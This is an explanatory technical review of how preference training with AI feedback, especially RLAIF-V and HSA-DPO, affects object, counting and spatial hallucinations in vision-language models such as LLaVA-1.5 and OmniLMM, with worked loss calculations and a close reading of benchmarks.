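# Counting and spatial errors in vision-language models after preference training with AI feedback

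## Hallucination in vision-language models and training on AI preferences

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. A user might ask it to describe a photograph or count the people at a bus stop. Part of the answer is often false, and the false part usually reads as smoothly as the rest. Researchers call a statement a hallucination if the image contradicts it or does not support it.

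Preference training is a common remedy for hallucination. The model produces two or more responses to the same image, a person or (in AI feedback) another model marks the better one, and training makes responses like it more likely. This usually leads to far fewer mentions of objects that are not in the image, as it did with RLAIF-V, one such method. Errors in counting and position might also become less common, but they might stay the same, or training might reinforce them and make the model more confident in them.

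### Three errors in one picture

In a hypothetical photograph of a desk, three cups stand to the left of a laptop, and there is no dog. A model describes it: "Four cups stand to the right of a laptop, and a dog sleeps on the floor." The dog is an object hallucination, a mention of something that is not in the image. "Four" is a counting error and "right" is a spatial error, both about cups that are in the image.

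An early study, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), tested only whether models reported objects that were not in the image, and left number, attributes and positions for future work. Most models of the time had been trained on descriptions of images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The study found that in four models, roughly half of the hallucinated objects in an image were among the ten most frequent objects in COCO. Models also tended to hallucinate objects that often appear alongside those in the image, such as a mouse or keyboard with a laptop.

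That pattern suggests why reducing one of the three errors need not reduce the others. A model can stop mentioning a dog that isn't in the picture by naming fewer things that usually go with desks, without extracting any more information from the picture. To correct "four" to "three", it needs to get the number from the image, though it can also avoid the error by no longer giving numbers.

### How an image reaches the language model

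LLaVA, the open model family behind much of this research, has a simple design, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes in one equation, $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$. CLIP, an image encoder pretrained on images and text, turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, $Z_v$. A learned matrix $W$ converts each of these into a visual token, a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The visual tokens, $H_v$, go before the user's text, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, and the language model processes them like any other context.

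LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small neural network (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). It takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and turns each into 576 visual tokens (*Script*, 2025), one for every patch of 14 by 14 pixels. No single token gives the number of cups, so the language model has to work it out from the tokens for several patches. It also has to work out which side of the laptop the cups are on from where those patches lie relative to others.

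Training runs in two stages. First, the encoder and the language model stay fixed while the part connecting them learns to support captioning. Then the model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. For the first LLaVA, GPT-4 wrote about 150,000 of these examples from captions and boxes marking object locations, without seeing the images. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) attribute part of the hallucination problem to such data, because some of the responses do not match the image. They also argue that whoever writes an example response does not know what the student model can make out in the image, so the model learns to state details it cannot perceive. Training on comparisons between the model's own responses is one way to counter this.

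### The training loop

Sun and colleagues had crowdworkers look at an image and two responses and choose the response with fewer hallucinations. Collecting 10,000 of these comparisons cost about $3,000. AI feedback uses the same procedure but replaces the crowdworkers with a model, called the judge, whose choices supply the labels. The model being trained is called the student.

Suppose the student samples two responses to "Describe this image" for the desk photograph. Response A is "Three cups stand to the left of a laptop, and a dog sleeps on the floor." Response B is "Four cups stand to the right of a laptop." The judge receives the image, the prompt and both responses, and outputs a preference. Response A has one error, the invented dog, and response B has two, the number of cups and their position. A judge that is good at catching invented objects but poor at counting will prefer B.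 The pair goes into the training set with B as the chosen response and A as the rejected one. Once the set has many thousands of pairs, the student trains on it, and the loop can start again with fresh samples.

The older way to use such pairs had two steps: fit a separate reward model that scores responses, then use reinforcement learning to raise the student's score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one step is enough. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss:

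$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log\sigma\bigl(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\bigr), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\bigl(\log p(y\mid x) - \log q(y\mid x)\bigr)$$

- $N$ is the number of preference pairs, and the sum runs over all of them.
- $x$ is the input. Rafailov and colleagues worked with text alone; for a vision-language model, $x$ is the image together with the prompt.
- $y_w$ is the chosen response ("w" for win) and $y_l$ the rejected one ("l" for lose).
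- $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the student, with its current weights, gives to response $y$.
- $q(y\mid x)$ is the probability from the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the student from before preference training.
- $s(y)$ is the score of a response. It is above zero when the student finds the response more likely than the reference model does.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
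- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the reference model holds the student back.

The formula follows from the older method, reinforcement learning from preferences, which maximises the reward $r(x,y)$ minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model. The best student under that rule gives each response a probability proportional to $q(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = s(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$, where $s(y)$ is the score under that best student and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, it cancels, leaving only the student and the reference model.

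At the start of training, the student equals the reference model, both scores are 0, and the loss on a pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls only to about 0.63, leaving much of the pressure to change. With $\beta = 0.5$, it falls to about 0.41. A larger $\beta$ therefore lets the student reach a given loss while staying closer to the reference model. This matters because the labels are informative only about responses fairly close to those the judge compared.

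Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the student still ranks in the wrong order. The loss does not identify which words led to the preference. If B is the chosen response, training raises the probability of its whole text, including "four" and "right". If two responses open with the same wrong count, the increase and decrease cancel exactly on those shared words, so the pair gives no direct correction there. DPO can therefore teach counting only through pairs with different counts, where the response with the better count tends to be chosen.

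### What the benchmarks measure

The oldest of the common measures is CHAIR, from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Later work on longer descriptions usually computes the second version over whole responses. The procedure covers 80 types of object from COCO. It splits the caption into words, makes them singular, groups synonyms and compares the result with the objects that people marked in the image. The false description of the desk mentions a cup, a laptop and a dog, so its CHAIRi is one third. Removing the dog leaves "Four cups stand to the right of a laptop", which gets a perfect score of zero. The procedure discards the number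 when it changes "cups" to "cup", and it ignores the word "right".

A further weakness of CHAIR, documented by Li and colleagues, is that caption length alone can change the score substantially. They gave LLaVA two prompts with nearly the same meaning, one asking for a "short caption" and the other for a "brief description". The second produced captions about 40 percent longer, and CHAIRs rose from 32.7 to 62.7 percent.

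Their alternative, POPE, consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half with the answer yes and half with the answer no. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the data set, or from those that most often appear with the objects in the picture. Yes/no answers remove the problem of length, and they revealed a tendency to say yes. In the random version, LLaVA answered yes 95 percent of the time and was right on 54 percent of questions. POPE tests only whether objects are present, so a model could answer every question correctly and still be unable to count or locate objects.

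*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,004 images in two tests. In the first, the model describes each image, and the scores concern only objects: a version of CHAIR; the share of descriptions with any hallucinated object; and coverage, the share of objects in the image that the description mentions. The second has 14,216 yes/no questions, of which 4,924 concern existence, 7,628 attributes and 1,664 relations. The attribute questions include some about number, such as "Are there three cups in this image?" LLaVA-1.5 answered 75.4 percent of the number questions correctly but rejected only 59.1 percent of the false numbers. These questions are also easier than counting because they supply a candidate number.

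Every relation question in AMBER has the form "Is there direct contact between the {object 1} and {object 2} in this image?" They don't cover whether one object is to the left or right of another, above it or behind it, so a model that always confuses left with right could get full marks. A rise in AMBER's relation score after preference training is evidence that the model judges contact better, but only weak evidence that it judges position better.

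Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench, which has 96 open questions in eight types crossed with 12 object topics, including 12 questions on counting and 12 on spatial relations. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6. The version they used could not take images, so it worked from a list of the objects in the picture and a human-written answer. GPT-4 matched human judgment 94 percent of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well. A bigger problem here is that each type has only 12 questions, so changing one answer's score from 0 to 6 shifts the type's average by half a point. They also picked the questions to make an early LLaVA model fail, so the scores are not error rates for ordinary use.

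### Counting and position in the models of 2026

Models have improved much since those benchmarks appeared. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images and found that hallucinated objects had almost disappeared from the recent models' descriptions. However, their prompt asked for a single sentence and told the model to omit objects that did not help explain the scene, which left little room for invented objects. They did not test counting or telling left from right.

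Results are worse on tests of counting and spatial structure. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) uses 900 computer-generated puzzles, 300 for each of three tasks. In the first, the model must name the face of an unfolded cube that will lie opposite a marked one after folding. In the second, it must count the blocks in a tower, including hidden blocks that support others. In the third, it must count the separate grey regions in a 10-by-10 grid, where squares connect only along an edge. Thirty adults solved 20 puzzles of each kind for comparison.

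| Correct answers in StateSight | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite face of a cube | 59.3% | 53.3% | 80.8% |
| Blocks in a tower | 33.3% | 18.7% | 68.8% |
| Grey regions in a grid | 28.3% | 7.3% | 64.3% |

Lin ran both models with reasoning switched off, and GPT-5.5 with low image detail, so these are not their best possible scores. The puzzles are also very different from photographs of desks. But models still fail some tasks of this kind at higher effort settings. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting solved 9 of 85 visual problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, against a human average of 96.1 percent. On four counting tasks with five problems each, GPT-5.5 got 3 of 20 right. Models also miscount everyday objects. In *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found no model above 60 percent on counting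 objects in images. Students had collected the questions because the chatbots of October 2025 got them wrong.

The newest models do much better on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 elementary problems, 316 of them with images, and the top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on single tries. Perception errors made up 73 percent of all wrong answers; 31 percent of wrong answers were misjudged positions, directions or paths, and 23 percent were miscounts. The problems had been chosen because some model had failed them. A model assigned the causes of the errors, and a second model agreed with it on 84 percent of cases.

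Extra reasoning helped little with counting. Kelly and colleagues grouped the problems into families of four close variants and measured the share of families in which a model solved all four variants on each of four tries. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased that share by 1.9 percentage points for object counting, compared with 13.1 points for spatial reasoning and 28.5 for following constraints in text. This fits a failure to extract the count from the image, which longer reasoning cannot easily correct.

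Two other tests from late 2026 provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53 percent of 8,573 failures by 24 models to visual perception, a category that includes facing direction and alignment. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gives a single example, with no error rate, in which GPT-6 Astra mistook a person looking left for one looking at the viewer in all three tries.

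None of these scores isolates the effect of AI feedback. The companies behind the leading models largely keep their training details private, and Murlidaran and Eckstein note that the architectures are undisclosed as well. A miscount could come from the image encoder, the instruction data or the preference labels, and a good score could come from training directly on counting. To separate these causes, researchers need a model they can train themselves, with scores for each type of error before and after training on AI feedback. Many of the experiments closest to this start from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model.

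## RLAIF-V: a judge that answers yes or no to each claim

RLAIF-V (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a method for reducing hallucination in which open models supply both the responses and the preference labels. When the paper was first released in 2024, such labels usually came from humans or from proprietary models such as GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that takes images.

Yu and colleagues trained two models. One was LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, whose judge was a much larger version of LLaVA-NeXT, the next model in the same family. The other was OmniLMM, an open model with 12 billion parameters, which was its own judge.

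### From responses to preference pairs

The student first answers each prompt several times. Only the random sampling differs between attempts, so the responses are similar in style and differ mainly in content. If a person wrote the preferred response and the student wrote the rejected one, the student might learn the person's writing style instead of the facts. Yu and colleagues checked this by replacing the student's preferred responses with ones from an existing set of human corrections. The labels became more accurate, but the trained model got worse.

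Next, Llama 3, Meta's open language model, splits each response into claims, following instructions to extract the facts as self-contained sentences and leave out opinions. It then rewrites each claim as a yes/no question, without changing the tense or adding anything. Llama 3 does both steps from the text alone, so a wrong count carries over into the question. For example, if a response wrongly mentions "four cups", the question becomes "Are there four cups?"

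The judge then receives the image and one question at a time. The procedure compares the probabilities that the judge gives to "yes" and "no", and rejects the claim if "no" is more likely. The score of a response $y$ is minus its number of rejected claims:

$$S(y) = -\,n_{\text{rej}}(y), \qquad n_{\text{rej}}(y) = \text{number of claims in } y \text{ with } p_{\text{no}} > p_{\text{yes}}$$

Two responses to the same prompt form a preference pair if their scores differ, and the one with the higher score is the chosen response. The student trains on these pairs with DPO, then generates new responses for the next round. The process runs for four rounds, each with 4,000 prompts. For the LLaVA-1.5 student, collecting the data took 48 hours on a machine with eight A100 chips, and training took six hours.

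Yu and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of having the judge give each response an overall score. The judge was told to award one point for naming no absent objects, one for correct attributes and positions, and one for correct relations, but its instructions did not mention the number of objects. Open models gave poor feedback this way, and splitting the response into claims worked much better. Splitting also makes the judge consider every stated count, which it can ignore when giving an overall score.

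However, extra claims can never raise a response's score. A claim leaves the score unchanged if the judge accepts it and lowers the score if the judge rejects it. A response that mentions "some cups" therefore does at least as well on that point as one that says "three cups". Yu and colleagues also tested dividing the number of rejections by the number of claims, which would give some credit for correct detail. People agreed with only 83.3 percent of the resulting pairs, compared with 96.7 percent for the plain count of rejections. On Object HalBench, which applies CHAIR to 300 responses, 27.1 percent of the trained model's responses contained an object not in the image, compared with 13.3 percent for the model trained using the plain count. This may be because a response can lower its share of rejected claims by adding safe, obvious ones.

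### Three cups, four cups and a dog

The desk photograph from earlier shows three cups, a laptop and no dog. Response A is "Three cups stand by a laptop, and a dog sleeps on the floor." Response B is "Four cups stand by a laptop." The probabilities below are hypothetical and represent a judge that is good at spotting invented animals but poor at counting.

| Response | Question to the judge | True answer | Probability of yes | Probability of no | Verdict |
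|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Are there three cups? | Yes | 0.71 | 0.29 | Accepted |
| A | Are the cups by a laptop? | Yes | 0.93 | 0.07 | Accepted |
| A | Is a dog asleep on the floor? | No | 0.04 | 0.96 | Rejected |
| B | Are there four cups? | No | 0.58 | 0.42 | Accepted |
| B | Are the cups by a laptop? | Yes | 0.93 | 0.07 | Accepted |

A scores −1 and B scores 0, so B is the chosen response. Training on this pair moves the student toward a true claim about the dog, but it also makes the false claim "Four cups" more likely and "Three cups" less likely.

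The judge accepted both "three" and "four", although they can't both be right. This can happen because the judge answers each question separately and no step compares the answers. The judge scored "three" higher than "four", 0.71 to 0.58, but the procedure discarded that difference when it reduced each answer to yes or no.

How often this happens depends on how readily the judge agrees with false claims. POPE found that models tend to say yes, and the same tendency appeared on AMBER, where Wang and colleagues found that most 2023 models answered only about 70 percent of the relation questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 also accepted many of the false numbers in AMBER. The LLaVA-NeXT judge was larger and newer, so it may well have done better.

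Even a perfect judge would not make this pair useful for training, because it would reject "four" as well. Both responses would then score −1, and the pair would drop out of the training data. If A had included a nonexistent cat as well as the nonexistent dog, it would score −2, and B would be the preferred response despite its wrong count. A perfect judge therefore helps with counting only when the response with the better count also has fewer errors overall.

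### When both responses miscount

Suppose A also says four: "Four cups stand by a laptop, and a dog sleeps on the floor." A judge that misses the wrong count scores A at −1 and B at 0, while a judge that notices it scores them at −2 and −1. B wins either way, so better counting by the judge doesn't change which response is preferred. Since both responses open with the same wrong count, the pair can teach the student to leave out the dog, but it does not directly correct "four".

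Such pairs are common when a student makes the same mistake consistently. If it outputs "four" in 90 percent of its responses and "three" in the rest, then 81 percent of random pairs have the wrong count in both responses, and only 18 percent have one of each. If it outputs "four" 99 percent of the time, only about 2 percent of pairs contain both counts, so the method helps least with the student's most consistent errors.

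Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of RLAIF-V in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*. They argue that because both responses come from the student, the method cannot effectively correct hallucinations that appear in both, and so needs a lot of data and several rounds.

Having someone other than the student write the correct response creates a different problem. DPO's loss depends on how much more likely the chosen response has become relative to the reference model. If the student initially gives the corrected response almost no probability, a tiny absolute increase can be a huge relative one. The loss is then low even though the student would still almost never produce the correction. This may help explain why human-written responses did poorly in Yu and colleagues' test.

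Yang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4V correct the student's responses, trained the student to imitate the corrections so that it would be likely to produce them, and only then applied DPO. After training on 4,800 examples, 13 percent of LLaVA-1.5's Object HalBench responses contained an invented object, compared with 16 percent for RLAIF-V in the same evaluation. Their main results cover objects and overall hallucination, so they don't show whether counts improved.

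### Large gains on objects, unclear gains on relations

RLAIF-V reduces object hallucination. For the LLaVA-1.5 student, the share of Object HalBench responses that mention an object not in the image fell from 54.5 to 10.5 percent. Yang and colleagues tested the released model and found a smaller fall, from 55.7 to 16.0 percent. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) found that the trained model also names fewer objects, which may explain part of the reduction.

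The improvement was much smaller when people looked for hallucinations of every kind. In Yu and colleagues' human evaluation, the student's overall hallucination rate fell by a relative 33.7 percent, compared with 80.7 percent on Object HalBench. The two tests differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that errors other than object hallucinations were harder to remove.

The closest thing to a result on position comes from RefoMB, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues built for this work. It has 120 images with three questions each, sorted into eight categories. GPT-4 compares the model's answer with GPT-4V's answer to the same question and judges which has fewer hallucinations. A model's trustworthiness score is the percentage of comparisons it wins, with ties apparently counting as half, so GPT-4V would score 50. GPT-4 works from a written description of each image rather than the image itself.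 These descriptions average 706 words, and GPT-4V and GPT-4 drafted them before people corrected and extended them. In a sample of 100 verdicts, people agreed with 96, compared with 85 for MMHal-Bench.

| Trustworthiness against GPT-4V | Questions | LLaVA-1.5 before | LLaVA-1.5 after | OmniLMM before | OmniLMM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation reasoning, test split | 38 | 36.8 | 39.5 | 35.5 | 56.6 |
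| Relation reasoning, development split | 14 | 33.3 | 42.0 | 33.3 | 57.1 |
| Attribute reasoning, test split | 32 | 42.2 | 35.9 | 48.4 | 55.7 |
| Attribute reasoning, development split | 12 | 29.2 | 38.5 | 40.3 | 45.8 |
| All categories, test split | 261 | 36.8 | 44.4 | 45.4 | 54.8 |
| All categories, development split | 99 | 36.9 | 47.2 | 44.7 | 58.1 |

On the test split, the LLaVA-1.5 student improved by 7.6 points overall but by only 2.7 points on relation questions, which is one extra win out of 38. Its attribute score fell by 6.3 points, or two wins out of 32, but rose on the development split. With the splits pooled, the relation score rises from about 36 to 40 and the attribute score falls from about 39 to 37. A win rate near 40 percent on 38 questions has a standard error of about 8 points, so none of these changes is good evidence of an effect.

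The student's larger gains on the test split were in coarse perception, or general scene description, where its score rose from 31 to 46, and in fine-grained perception of objects and their attributes, where it rose from 50.0 to 59.8.

The categories also mix counting and spatial questions with other kinds. Relation reasoning covers both spatial relationships and ties between people. One of its questions asks about the relationships among a man, a woman and a child crossing a street, and the useful answer is that they are a family. Attribute reasoning means inferring things like an object's function or a person's identity, so a lower score there does not show that counting got worse. The question "How many people are in the picture?" appears under logical reasoning, together with mathematics and code. That category has only eight test questions, too few to measure counting even if they all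 involved it.

Wrong counts and positions can still affect any category, because GPT-4's instructions list both among the errors to look for. But the published scores do not separate them from other errors.

### The model that judged itself

OmniLMM is the main evidence that relation scores can improve. After the model was trained on its own judgments, its relation score on the test split rose from 35.5 to 56.6, a gain of eight questions out of 38. Its score on the development split rose similarly. The gain is hard to dismiss as noise, although it is slightly under two standard errors if the two test results are treated as independent samples.

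A model can improve by judging itself because checking a single claim is a different task from writing a description. In the middle of a long response, a model may add a detail because it fits what it has already written, then reject that detail when asked about it directly. Self-judging can remove errors of this sort, but it can't do much about errors that the model repeats when asked directly.

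Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FINER*, tested the same pair of models on other benchmarks, where the gain on relation questions almost disappeared. After RLAIF-V training, OmniLMM's score rose from 51.7 to 52.2 percent on CRPE's relation questions and from 86.9 to 87.4 percent on AMBER's yes/no questions. Its accuracy fell by 0.3 points on POPE and 2.7 on DASH, which both test whether objects are present. On NaturalBench, which gives credit only when a model answers a whole group of related questions correctly, its score fell from 26.9 to 19.4 percent.

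The trained model did much better on benchmarks that let it write its own answers. Its average on MMHal-Bench rose from 3.5 to 4.0 out of 6, and its HaloQuest score rose from 39.9 to 62.4. In free text, a model can avoid a hallucination by leaving out a doubtful detail, but a yes/no question requires an answer about that detail. The RefoMB gain may therefore come more from what the trained model mentions than from better perception of relations. Different benchmarks also test different relations, so the CRPE result does not prove that the RefoMB gain was illusory.

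The LLaVA-1.5 student shows a similar trade-off in Yang and colleagues' evaluation on the hardest version of POPE. After RLAIF-V training, it was more cautious about answering "yes". The share of its "yes" answers that were correct rose from 89.1 to 95.0 percent, but its overall accuracy fell from 84.9 to 81.6 percent. Half the questions concern objects that are present, so these figures imply that it recognised about 67 percent of those objects, down from about 80 percent.

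### An answer about positions that gives few positions

An example in Yu and colleagues' paper shows how a cautious answer can win on RefoMB. The question is "What are the positions of the people in the picture?" and the picture shows a woman at a desk with a calculator and a book.

GPT-4V answers that one person appears to be seated at a desk, facing the viewer, with hands over a calculator and books or binders to the right. The trained OmniLMM answers that a woman is at a desk, doing something with a calculator and a book, perhaps in a study or workplace. Its answer omits which way she is facing, where her hands are and what is on either side of her.

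GPT-4 picks the trained model's answer as both more accurate and more helpful because GPT-4V described the woman as facing the viewer, while the reference description has her eyes lowered towards the book. This verdict is debatable, since someone can face the viewer while looking down. Even if GPT-4V was wrong, it gave more of the information that the question asked for, whereas the trained model's answer contained hardly any positions to get wrong.

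Yu and colleagues do not print OmniLMM's answer from before training, so we can't tell from the example whether RLAIF-V made it vaguer. The LLaVA-1.5 student gives a similar answer in another example. When asked for a thorough description of a truck full of people, it mentions "numerous people" but doesn't give a number or say what is on the left or right. Such vagueness may be good behaviour if the model can't count the crowd. It would reduce counting errors in descriptions, but it would not help a user who asks how many people are on the truck.

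RefoMB also measures how often a model wins overall, taking helpfulness into account. On the development split, OmniLMM's trustworthiness on relation questions rose by about 24 points, but its overall win rate rose only from 16.1 to 17.9 percent. One would expect this if the answers became safer without becoming much more useful. On the larger test split, though, the overall win rate rose from 25.0 to 39.5 percent, so vagueness is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

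### How well the judges could count

The appendix to *RLAIF-V* lists OmniLMM's own MMHal-Bench scores by question type. Yu and colleagues included them to compare hallucination patterns across models, but the scores also give an idea of what OmniLMM could contribute as a judge.

| MMHal-Bench score, out of 6 | OmniLMM | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 4.92 | 3.83 |
| Spatial relations | 3.42 | 2.17 |
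| Counting | 2.42 | 1.75 |

OmniLMM's counting score is about half its attribute score. Its average counting answer is rated below 3, the threshold under which MMHal-Bench treats an answer as a hallucination. Its score for spatial relations is one point higher than its counting score, which is consistent with self-judging having helped more with relations. However, each score is based on 12 questions, and these are open questions, whereas a judge only has to accept or reject a number it is given.

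Yu and colleagues considered having GPT-4V grade RefoMB from the images, but found that it made mistakes about which objects were present and how many there were, so GPT-4 grades from written descriptions instead. The judges that produced the training labels had to rely on the images without such descriptions, and both scored below GPT-4V on RefoMB's development split before any RLAIF-V training. Some unreliability is more acceptable in training labels than in a benchmark, because errors in different directions can partly cancel over thousands of pairs. The errors will not cancel if a judge tends consistently to overcount or undercount.

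The 96.7 percent human agreement with the labels does not rule this out, because agreeing only meant thinking the chosen response was at least as good as the rejected one. In the example with the cups, many people would prefer the response with the wrong count to the one with an imaginary dog. They would then agree with the judge's label, even though it rewards "four".

Yu and colleagues also used the RLAIF-V preference pairs from OmniLMM's first round to train four other models, including LLaVA-1.5, and all four hallucinated less. *MiniCPM-V* (2024), which describes a model small enough to run on a phone, adopted the method with 6,000 pairs from 3,000 images. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) used pairs from RLAIF-V to train newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Reusing pairs avoids the need to judge new responses, but any wrong counts in the chosen responses remain in the training data.

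## HSA-DPO: gains in object existence and number, little in relations

RLAIF-V treats an invented dog and a wrong number alike, as one rejected claim each, whereas HSA-DPO (hallucination severity-aware DPO) sorts errors by type and gives more weight to serious ones. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used HSA-DPO to train the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. They found that object existence and number improved most, while relations and actions improved only a little. If that result holds up, AI feedback can reduce counting errors as well as invented objects. However, the comparison has some problems.

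### From a faulty description to a preference pair

The method starts with about 6,000 responses from the student, 5,000 of them image descriptions and 1,000 answers to reasoning questions. For the answers, GPT-4V checks each sentence against the image and tags those with an error about an object, an attribute or a relationship. It also rates each error's severity from 1 (minor) to 3 (major) and gives reasons for the tag and the rating.

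For the descriptions, GPT-4 does the same job without the image. It uses Visual Genome, in which people drew boxes around parts of each picture and wrote a phrase for each box, so the labels don't depend on how well a model interprets the image. GPT-4 can tell whether the cups are left of the laptop by comparing two horizontal coordinates. Counting is less direct, because boxes can overlap and several phrases may describe the same cup. The instructions also have no tag for a wrong number, so GPT-4 has to label it as an object or attribute error.

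HSA-DPO then trains a detector on these labels, using an open model with 40 billion parameters that works from the image alone. The detector finds the errors in further responses from the student, and LLaVA-1.6 rewrites each response to remove them. The rewrite becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. This produced about 8,000 pairs, and the labels from GPT-4 and GPT-4V cost less than $600.

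Most of the benefit depends on the detector. When Xiao and colleagues had the rewriter correct responses without the detector's findings, 42.1 percent of the trained model's Object HalBench responses mentioned an object not in the image, compared with 5.3 percent for the full method. An error that the detector misses will probably remain in the chosen response.

How well it detects each type of error therefore matters. The first version of the paper, which Xiao, He and colleagues (2024) released under the same title, includes an appendix with a small test on 150 hand-labelled text segments from 54 images. The group sizes below follow from the published percentages.

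| | Detector | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Object errors given the right type (of 40) | 92.5% | 47.5% |
| Attribute errors given the right type (of 22) | 31.8% | 54.5% |
| Relationship errors given the right type (of 19) | 47.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct segments flagged as errors (of 69) | 14% | 78% |

GPT-4V looks much better on relationships, but it flagged nearly everything, including 54 of the 69 correct segments. The detector's low scores are also less damaging than they look, because the rewriter receives the detector's reason and can still fix an error with the wrong tag. The detector gave 28 of the 81 errors the wrong type or none, but it missed only 9 entirely. The test has 19 relationship errors, so it's hard to be more precise.

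### What severity does to the loss

In ordinary DPO, the loss on a pair depends on $s(y_w) - s(y_l)$, the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. HSA-DPO multiplies the second score by a severity $S$:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\bigl(s(y_w) - S\,s(y_l)\bigr), \qquad S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} h_j$$

Here $T$ is the number of sentences in the rejected response and $h_j$ is the severity for sentence $j$, which is 0 if the sentence has no error. The chosen response gets no weight, as in the default settings of Xiao and colleagues' released code.

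In the table, the rejected response is a single sentence and $\beta$ is 0.1, as in the experiments. The "push" is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to a response's log-probability, so it measures how strongly training raises or lowers that probability.

| | Severity 1 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Upward push on the chosen response | 0.050 | 0.050 |
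| Downward push on the rejected response | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| Loss once the chosen response is twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely | 0.626 | 0.564 |
| Upward push at that point | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Downward push at that point | 0.047 | 0.129 |

At the start of training, a severity of 3 triples the pressure to make the faulty response less likely, but it doesn't increase the pressure to make the correction more likely. This may suit invented objects, which the student can stop mentioning. For a wrong count, if the right answer is "three", making "four" less likely does not by itself make "three" more likely than "five".

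The weighting also affects words that both responses share. Ordinary DPO leaves a shared opening alone because the two pushes cancel. In HSA-DPO, a push proportional to $1 - S$ remains. For example, suppose a picture shows three cups and no dog, and the rejected response is "Four cups stand by a laptop, and a dog sleeps on the floor." If the detector catches only the dog, the rewrite will be "Four cups stand by a laptop." With a severity of 3, training makes the shared "four" less likely. But if the same response had four more sentences without detected errors, $S$ would be 0.6, and training would make "four" more likely. The direction depends on the severity of the dog error and the length of the response, not on whether "four" is correct.

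This could reinforce wrong counts, but only if many severity scores are below 1, which the published formula allows. Xiao and colleagues' first version instead weights sentences by length and gives a score range of 1 to 4. With scores in that range, training would never directly raise the probability of the shared words.

### Fewer invented objects, but more false agreement

On Object HalBench, HSA-DPO cut the share of responses mentioning an object not in the image from 46.3 to 5.3 percent, below GPT-4V's 13.6 percent. This is one of the largest reductions by a method of this kind on LLaVA-1.5.

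The result on POPE is harder to interpret. On its adversarial version, the hardest one, the F1 score rose from 84.5 to 84.9. F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of present objects that the model recognises. Xiao and colleagues' appendix gives the parts separately:

| POPE, adversarial questions | Before | After HSA-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.5% | 84.0% |
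| Precision | 91.0% | 80.2% |
| Recall | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Share of "yes" answers | 43.3% | 56.2% |

Half of the questions are about absent objects, so these figures imply that the model wrongly accepted about 8 percent of absent objects before training and 22 percent afterwards. This rate rose even though the model had almost stopped inventing objects in its descriptions. The increase isn't a general effect of AI feedback, since RLAIF-V made LLaVA-1.5 less likely to answer yes.

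### The evidence that number improved

Xiao and colleagues tested the trained model on AMBER's yes/no questions and plotted F1 scores for existence, attribute, state, number, action and relation. It beat LLaVA-1.5 on all six. They write that the method was more effective for existence and number and brought "limited improvement" in relation and action, but they don't give the size of any gain in the text. AMBER's relation questions are only about contact between objects, so the chart doesn't measure left-right errors.

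The gain in number is the best evidence so far that counting can improve along with object existence, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model counts better. AMBER supplies a candidate number, so the F1 score can change because a model has become more or less likely to agree, as happened on POPE.

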